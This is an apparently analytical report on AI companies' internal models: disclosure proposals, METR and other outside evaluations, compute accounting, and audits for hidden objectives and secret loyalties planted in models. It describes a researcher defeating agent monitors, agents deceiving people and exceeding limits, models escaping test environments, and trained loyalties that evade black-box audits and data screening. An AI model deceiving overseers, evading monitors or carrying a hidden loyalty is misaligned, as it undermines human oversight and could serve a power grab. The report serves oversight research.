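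Disclosure might also help thieves. METR accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection, and compares responsible disclosure to handling a new software flaw, which the finder doesn't announce immediately. An exact description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that managed to read it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour, which it can mostly describe in public, and the safeguards that catch violations, which it should describe only through secure channels. Knowing how many people have access, or when they got it, would help a thief much less. Silence doesn't reliably hide a model either, since news of Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic announced it.

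The worry about racing is harder to answer. If one company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures in confidential reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But totals would hide which company had made the largest shift. If five companies of equal size each used 10% of their computing power to run AI for their own research, and one raised its share to 60%, the industry average would rise only to 20%, which might look like steady growth at all five.

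Rivals are also one of the checks on a power grab, and they can't respond to a lead they don't know about. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish a broad description of their lead in capability and give the computing figures only to regulators and legislators. This would still put some pressure on rivals to race, as any announcement of an impressive model does.

A company that must publish its failures may prefer not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose confidential reviews, which would reduce the embarrassment, though the regulator would still form an opinion of the company. Delaney and colleagues usefully add that a company that leaves out a kind of evidence should have to explain why it was uninformative. They also want each report to present the best arguments against its own conclusions. A company could still run a weak test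 and report a good result, but it couldn't stop testing unnoticed.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a company with poor practices might point to a competitor whose practices are worse. They also acknowledge that companies could treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to do.

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but they didn't estimate how much staff time or money this would take. Some of the later work would be cheap because companies already keep records of spending, staff numbers and computing use. Tests such as RE-Bench are harder to run reliably, though developers already use them when they release leading models. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent tests, concentrate on their riskiest model and write a short report when little has changed. A company with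 more than $500 million in annual revenue should be able to afford that, but a company whose models change every week could spend a lot of time arguing about which changes count.

### Would the answers reveal a power grab?

The table below rates the proposed disclosures against Forethought's three risk factors. The ratings are this report's own and assume the company answers honestly. "Yes" means the answer would directly show the danger. "Partly" means it would give a clue, or show whether the company had made the danger easier or harder to bring about.

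The first 15 rows are questions from Charnock and colleagues, in their original order. Forethought proposed the next three, Chan and colleagues the two after those, and Delaney and colleagues the last three. The table leaves out measures that repeat an earlier row or mainly track the pace of automation.

| What the company reports | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access | What an honest answer would show |
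|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | No | Partly | Partly | Whether an unreleased model exists, and which products might share its faults |
| Scores on AI research tests | No | No | Partly | One part of the internal lead |
| Share of computing for internal models | No | No | Partly | How much the company relies on them |
| Differences from public models | No | No | Yes | What insiders can do that outsiders can't |
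| Kinds of task | Partly | Partly | No | Whether AI has taken over staff's work, including the training of new models |
| Time without human steering | Partly | Partly | No | How far the work still depends on people who might object |
| Human review of training changes | Partly | Partly | No | Whether someone could alter a model unseen |
| Safeguards | No | Partly | Partly | Whether anyone else can see an insider's requests |
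| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | No | Partly | No | Whether monitors catch a deceptive model |
| Misalignment and monitoring scores | No | Partly | No | Signs of a clumsy loyalty |
| Prohibited uses | Partly | Partly | No | Whether the company forbids planting a loyalty |
| Staff rules and reporting channels | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether employees can report an abuse |
| Behaviours monitored, and responses | No | Partly | No | Whether monitors look for loyalties or only for disobedience |
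| Reviews of internal practices | No | No | No | How often the company updates its rules |
| Who has access | No | Partly | Yes | How many people can use the best model, and how senior they are |
| Full rules for internal models | Yes | No | No | Whom the model obeys and what it refuses |
| Who uses computing power, and for what | No | Partly | Yes | Large private projects and unexplained training runs |
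| Safeguards against coups, and a risk assessment | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether the company treats its own leaders as a possible danger |
| What AI may do without approval | Partly | Partly | No | Which orders need nobody else's consent |
| Researchers on each team | Partly | Partly | No | How many people could still refuse or notice |
| Help to insiders beyond public models | No | No | Yes | How much a malicious insider would gain |
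| Number of people at each level of access | No | Partly | Yes | Who can reach the least restricted versions |
| Vetting and security violations | No | Partly | No | Whether staff have already broken the rules |

No item in a company's report would directly show that a model has a secret loyalty. A company can honestly report its rules, tests and staff numbers without knowing that someone has tampered with a model, so finding a secret loyalty would require examining the model and its training records. Reports are more useful for revealing exclusive access, because the company can state who has permission to use a model.

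Of the four questions that Charnock and colleagues prioritize, only the one about differences from public models gets a "yes". Most of the list concerns accidents and misaligned AI, and it would work well for those. But anyone who wants warning of a power grab should add four items to the priorities: who has access, who uses the computing power, what rules the internal models follow, and when staff first got them. Charnock and colleagues connect the access question with insider risk and concentrated control.

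When a company discloses how many people have access to a model, it should count the users of each version separately. A report that 3,000 employees use its newest model could hide the fact that only five people have a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests. A small number isn't necessarily suspicious, because a responsible company would let very few people use such a version. Outsiders would also need to know whether those few include executives and whether someone independent of those users reviews the logs.

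Delaney and colleagues come closest to covering misuse by a company's own leaders. They define insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which could include a chief executive. The harms they list are tampering with the training of later models, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and theft of the weights. A company could follow their guide and still never discuss whether its leaders might use a model to gain political power, so Forethought's separate assessment of coup risk would still be useful.

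### A one-page example

Larkfield AI, an invented company, sells a model called Lark 4, and its staff have been using an unreleased successor, Lark 5. Larkfield sent regulators a first report within 14 days and now reports every quarter. The middle column of the table shows what the public gets. Regulators, legislators from both main parties and an outside auditor also get the information in the right-hand column.

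**Larkfield AI: internal use of AI, January to March 2027**

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Lark 5, in use since 11 January | Standard version from 11 January; helpful-only version from 4 January |
| Compared with Lark 4 | Much better at hacking and AI research, slightly better at most other work | Full scores, and tests of how much it would help a malicious insider |
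| Work | Writes code and training data; often runs for several hours unsteered | List of systems it can change, and which changes need human approval |
| Review | Human experts review 70% of changes to the training process | Results for each team; 12 changes had no review of any kind |
| Computing power | Lark 5 uses about half of the power for running models internally | 100,000 chips in total; the executive office has 4,000 of them for "strategic planning" |
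| Access to the standard version | About 1,500 of 2,000 staff, at all levels | Numbers by team and seniority |
| Access to the helpful-only version | Fewer than 20 people | 14 safety researchers, three security staff and the chief executive |
| Rules | The standard version must refuse to plant loyalties or evade security; the helpful-only version has no such rule | Full text of the rules, with test results |
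| Logs | The security team reviews use of both versions | No logs for the executive office from 3 to 8 March; cause unknown |
| Incidents | Two attempts by Lark 5 to get round restrictions, neither harmful | Times, tasks, causes and repairs |
| Main reason for doubt | Tests may miss rare behaviour in long tasks | The security team reports to the chief executive |

The public would learn that a stronger model exists, how long staff have had it, and that a few people can use a version that does not refuse requests. This is more than outsiders usually know about an unreleased model, and it would not help a thief much.

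The annex gives regulators and legislators reason to ask about the chief executive. He has the helpful-only version, his office controls 4,000 chips for a vaguely described project, and six days of its logs are missing. This could all be innocent, since he might be planning new data centres and logging software does fail. But someone at Larkfield has to include these facts in the report, and the chief executive could order that person to omit them.

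## Who has been allowed to inspect internal models, and what did they learn?

A chief executive can order staff to leave something out of a report, but the omission is harder to hide if outsiders can also use the company's models, read its records and talk to its employees. AI companies have let a few organisations do parts of this, most often METR, the research organisation that argued in 2025 for testing models before wide internal use. METR's *Featured Research* lists assessments starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. The companies took part voluntarily, so they had considerable influence over the terms.

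### Tests before a release

Most of these inspections took place shortly before a launch. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, as well as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the candidates for launch.

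Government testers see some models before the public does. Companies don't pay these testers, but the testers can examine only what a company agrees to share. The federal review that President Trump set up in June 2026 is also voluntary. If a company doesn't plan to release a model, there is no launch to arrange a test for.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly against testing only the final version of a model. Like METR, Apollo warns that serious risks can arise during internal use, and it adds that many of them depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It points out that the Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development than final-version tests do. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about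 timing is hard to dispute.

Even a well-equipped tester may not control what it publishes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not tell whether the approval process had changed the post.

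### Four companies in one month

METR had already shown that better terms were possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and wasn't tied to any release. It therefore covered almost three weeks in which Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, which the company hadn't yet announced.

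METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and their raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a questionnaire and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR could reuse the questionnaire, and OpenAI updated some of its answers in June for the GPT-5.6 Sol test.

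According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR added its own evidence, including results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

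The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But until a company had approved the release of any non-public information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected which redactions it resisted. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a reader worried about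 one company's leaders would want those comparisons.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

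METR found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. This fits Davidson's expectation that strategic skill would develop later than coding skill. It also suggests that in early 2026 an internal model would have been more useful to people plotting a power grab for programming than for political advice.

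The definition of a rogue deployment leaves out the case that matters most here, misuse by a company's own leaders. If a chief executive secretly ordered a thousand agents to work on a coup, the deployment would not count as rogue, because the agents would have a human's knowledge and permission. This limit was reasonable because METR was studying misaligned AI, but a company could pass the assessment while its leaders misused its models.

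One part of the project came close to testing for insider misuse by accident. A METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, and played the part of an AI model trying to defeat the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR found this less alarming than it sounds because monitors can normally read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

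That is a good reason to think current models would struggle to defeat the monitors, but it doesn't apply to employees, who can plan in private. The researcher, a skilled person with inside access, did defeat the system while testing it, though it was designed to catch AI agents and Anthropic may have other controls on its staff.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its list of assessments still contained only the first on 23 October.

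### Reviews of a company's own reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models will commit sabotage. It published a review of the pilot report in October 2025 and a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report on 12 March 2026. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for 16 days, but a review of the Opus 4.6 report couldn't cover that model.

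METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted Anthropic's view that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could reach its own view of the evidence because it had seen a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data.

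Time limited the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and one researcher from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

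One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators at least knew what event they were looking for and when it had happened, whereas someone searching the same logs for an executive's private project would know neither. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that METR has since begun to investigate incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

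### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to examine the speed of the company's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

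On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though it was very unsure of that number. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

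The result makes the internal lead look larger. If Anthropic's index is comparable with Epoch AI's, and its earlier pace matched the general trend, a 3.5-month lead now corresponds to about 8 points (confidence interval 6 to 12) instead of about 4.

The trend was less clear from released models alone. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the margin of error, but the additional recent models are good evidence about whether a single jump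 explains the trend.

Readers can't check most of these findings for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but it said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

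Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, and the conclusions METR published weren't flattering to a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment as it would on a financial auditor's, without the professional rules and regulators that govern auditors.

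### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld information.

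Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The access may be similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and doesn't have a bank inspector's legal authority. The acceleration study was a separate project that started before this programme.

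Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and won't need permission, though Anthropic can still redact what they write.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture is in tension with that principle. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but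 its consultants would still have a reason to avoid a report that embarrasses Anthropic.

OpenAI moved later and gave less access. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, one of which was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November it named its assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

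- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, beginning in early December.
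- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training and find faults. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. This limit on publication is the most important restriction for the question of internal models. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-level".

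The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This is an improvement because the committee will get information from an organization that doesn't report to OpenAI's leaders.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

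OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors may approach. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list, even if the employee contacted Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

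A dispute in October may make employees more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and even an unjustified fear would make interviews less useful.

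### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
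| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly about the properties of a particular system | Yes; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Covers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer claims for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Higher than AAL-2, but not enough to rule out serious deception | No |
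| AAL-4 | The deepest access, with the fewest assumptions about the company's honesty | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need access to a model's internal workings, its training processes, records of governance and computing use, and staff. Brundage and colleagues would let a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days.

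METR's Frontier Risk Report went beyond a test of one system, so it had some features of AAL-2, but it relied heavily on what the companies told METR. METR's position inside Anthropic should let it check more. Neither arrangement comes near AAL-4, the only level at which auditors could rule out the kind of deception that a power grab by company leaders would require.

### Who set the terms

| Inspection | Who chose the scope? | Who paid? | Could the company end or limit it? | Did it look for misuse by insiders? |
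|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Limited to versions the company supplied | Governments | Yes, it was voluntary | No, the institutes tested models |
| METR's sabotage report reviews | Anthropic's reports set the subject | METR took no payment | Yes, it was voluntary | No, the subject was sabotage by AI |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, with the companies' agreement | METR took no payment | Yes, and at first without any public notice | No, but one test of monitors is relevant |
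| Hugging Face inquiry | The incident, within the access OpenAI gave | METR took no payment | Yes, OpenAI controlled the days on site | No, the subject was the agents' behaviour |
| Acceleration study at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR agreed on the question | METR took no payment | Yes, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, within limits on access | METR takes no payment | Yes, but Anthropic can't veto findings | Not a stated aim, though METR may report on company practices |
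| Transluce inside OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Yes, OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No |

METR refuses payment, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access and for free use of their models. A company that dislikes a report can make the next one harder to write by restricting either.

None of these inspections set out to discover whether a company's leaders were misusing its models. Apollo's work at OpenAI may come closest, because it will test the claim, among others, that training didn't give models an incentive to undermine their developers. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not count as undermining its developer. But to test the claim, Apollo will see training data and records of how staff intervened in training, where someone who planted such a loyalty might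 have left traces. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

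## Could disclosure or audits catch leaders who want to hide a power grab?

Leaders hiding a power grab would do better to keep outsiders from knowing what to ask for than to refuse an auditor's request, since a refusal would show that something is missing. Even if a chief executive and a few allies preparing to seize power approved everything the company disclosed and lied when necessary, outsiders might still catch them through a complete list of the company's models, accounts of its computing power, tests for secret loyalties, or an employee who talks.

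### A complete list of models

An auditor can't test a model without running it or examining its weights, and only the company can give that access to an internal model. If the company doesn't disclose a model, the auditor can't test it. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could go years without complying with the proposed federal duty to hand over code and weights, and officials would find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

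The list would have to cover versions as well as models. Kwon and Casper note that one assessed system can split into several variants that then develop separately. A plotter's version might differ from the tested one only by a small add-on file or a system prompt. For each version, the company would have to identify the parent model, the data used to modify it, any add-ons and standing instructions, the location of every copy, and the people who can run it. An honest list would immediately show whether anyone had exclusive access to a version.

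A list also lets auditors check that nobody has changed a model since they tested it. Forethought suggests taking a hash of the weights straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight gives a different code. If the model on the company's servers still matches the hash, it is the one the auditors tested. But a match wouldn't reveal tampering before the first hash was taken, or a second model on a server the auditors never saw.

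Evaluators might still discover a model that a company left off its list. A large model takes up a lot of storage, its training leaves records, and other programs may call on it. Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could look for these signs, but auditors who only receive documents could not. A signed list also makes concealment riskier, because an executive who signs a false one can no longer claim that nobody asked and has told a specific lie that an employee might recognise. Auditors still couldn't prove that the list was complete, since a missing model might be on machines they don't know about.

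### Accounting for a million chips

Every model needs chips, so accounting for a company's computing power might reveal activity that the list leaves out. Northmere AI, an invented company, has one million chips. Auditors confirm that total from purchase records and data centre visits, then subtract the average number of chips the company says it used during one quarter.

| Northmere AI | Chips |
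|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 |
| Declared training and experiments | −450,000 |
| Declared customer use | −350,000 |
| Declared internal use | −120,000 |
| Remainder | 80,000 |

The remainder is the maximum number of chips that could have been in undeclared use. The actual number will be lower, because some of those chips will have been broken or idle. If repair and power records show that 50,000 of them did no work, the maximum falls to 30,000.

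That could still hide a lot. On the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for gpt-oss-120b, each chip performs about 8 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 80,000 chips could do the following:

- One day's work: 80,000 × 8 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^24 calculations
- Time to reach the state laws' threshold: 10^26 ÷ (5.5 × 10^24) ≈ 18 days

With 30,000 chips, reaching the threshold would take about seven weeks, which still fits within the quarter. The accounts would be more useful for ruling out a very large project. If they are accurate, nobody at Northmere can be secretly using half the company's chips.

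They wouldn't reveal misuse inside a declared category. Suppose the chief executive takes 6,000 of the 120,000 chips for internal use, runs an AI on them to plan a coup, and labels the work "strategy research". If each copy of the model needs eight chips, 750 copies could work on the plan day and night. The table would still show 80,000 chips unaccounted for. The executive could also overstate how many chips a category uses. If training really used 430,000 chips, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, but the table would still show 80,000.

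Auditors can compare customer use with the company's bills, but internal research has no outside customer to confirm it, so they would need to know who ran each large job and what it did. Forethought suggests logging sensitive requests to AI research systems and comparing them with the official duties of whoever made them. It also suggests requiring more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power. Auditors would also have to look beyond the company's own data centres, for example at chips it rents or another business the chief executive owns.

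Planting a secret loyalty may use so little computing power that no account would show it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did it by training open-weight models on about 60,000 artificial conversations, each seen about 1.35 times. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters. If a conversation averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the training took roughly:

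60,000 × 1.35 × 1,000 × 6 × 32 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 calculations

One of Northmere's chips could do that in under six hours, and the company has more than two billion chip-hours in a quarter. A frontier model would need more chip-hours than this small one, but still too few to notice in the quarterly total.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

If auditors do get the right model, they have to find out whether it is secretly working for someone. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game that tests this kind of detection. One side trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and teams with different tools and levels of access tried to discover the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored.

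*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Methods that used sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as one that responds to computer code.

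The result shows that people can find a hidden objective even when a model has learned to deny it. But the test involved one model, and the teams were playing a game whose purpose was to find something. An auditor at a real company might spend weeks on an honest model without knowing when to stop. People who planted a loyalty in a company's model might also have more money and better AI than the auditors.

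Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a repeatable test, which is difficult with people because they can't play again once they know the answer. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others included flattery and invented citations. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

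The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with its best tool. That tool had the model continue many unfinished texts outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned to hide. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. For these, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

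Some of the tools for studying a model's internals even hindered the investigator. One steered the model towards honesty but often produced false confessions, which wasted the investigator's time. In other cases the tools produced good evidence that the investigator misread. A better investigator could probably do more with the same tools, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model. But the researchers thought their artificial behaviours might be easier to find than ones that arise less directly.

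Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalty by training three sizes of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 model to favour one politician. If a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved normally. It showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations where the same situation involved a different politician.

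They then tried to find the loyalty without looking at the weights or the training data. Their five methods included asking the model directly and writing the first words of its answer to get it to reveal the loyalty.

| What the auditors knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that triggers this one | 0% |
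| The politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

An automated auditing program did no better than chance unless it was given both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the results were hard to interpret. The program drew loyal responses in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had tampered with it. Auditors would have to run the same test with other names for comparison. When the researchers did this with the middle-sized model, using the five simpler methods, it gave loyal responses 18% of the time for the politician it had been altered to favor and 4% to 8% of the time for each of four others.

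A company audit has a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty than a search with no suspects. There may be thousands of politicians, officials and foreign governments that a model could serve, but a company has only a few leaders, and auditors could test each of their names against comparable outsiders. But this advantage was small in models whose loyal examples made up an eighth or less of the training data, where knowing the politician revealed the loyalty in at most 3% of responses. A careful executive could also teach the model to recognise a code phrase instead of a name.

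Public use can expose a cruder bias. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) cites a publicly released frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior may not have been a deliberate loyalty, but outsiders could find it only because they could use the model.

### What the training data adds

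Lamerton and Roger did better when they looked at the training data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 conversations and asked it to rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. When one eighth of the data came from the loyalty training, so did five of the seven conversations with the top rating. At one sixteenth the figure was three of five, and at one thirty-second it was one of three. These numbers are very small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation.

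The method might still work on a much larger scale. In each sample, two harmless conversations got the top rating, or about 2%, while the monitor gave that rating to roughly 40% of the loyal ones. Suppose plotters hid 48,000 loyal conversations among 48 million ordinary ones. At the same rates:

- False alarms: 48 million × 0.02 = 960,000
- Loyal conversations flagged: 48,000 × 0.4 = 19,200
- Share of flagged conversations that are loyal: 19,200 ÷ 979,200 ≈ 2%

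Someone who read 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations would expect to find about four loyal ones. Lamerton and Roger didn't test whether a loyalty would survive that much dilution. But in the three diluted models they did test, the training included about 48,000 exposures to loyal examples, while a simple backdoor that made a model praise the politician after a fixed phrase needed fewer than 900. So more flexible loyalties may leave more evidence in the training data, at least with present methods.

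Plotters could defeat this check by giving auditors an edited copy of the data, or they might use data that looks innocent. Earlier experiments passed on preferences through lists of numbers, and Lamerton and Roger warn that similar methods could get past monitoring altogether.

Forethought wants auditors to see the weights, the training data, the code that trained the model, the code that generated the data, and the full history of changes to that code. Falsifying all of these is much harder than falsifying one. If someone removed 48,000 conversations from the data, for instance, the training records might still show how much data the model was trained on. If companies refuse to give outsiders full access, Forethought would accept having internal teams examine everything and outside auditors examine less. That would help against a rogue researcher, but less against a chief executive who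 can dismiss the internal team.

The experiments provide stronger support for asking for training data than for relying on current methods of reading weights. Auditors still need the weights to check which model they have, use every testing method, and re-examine the model years later with better tools.

### Employees who report what they see

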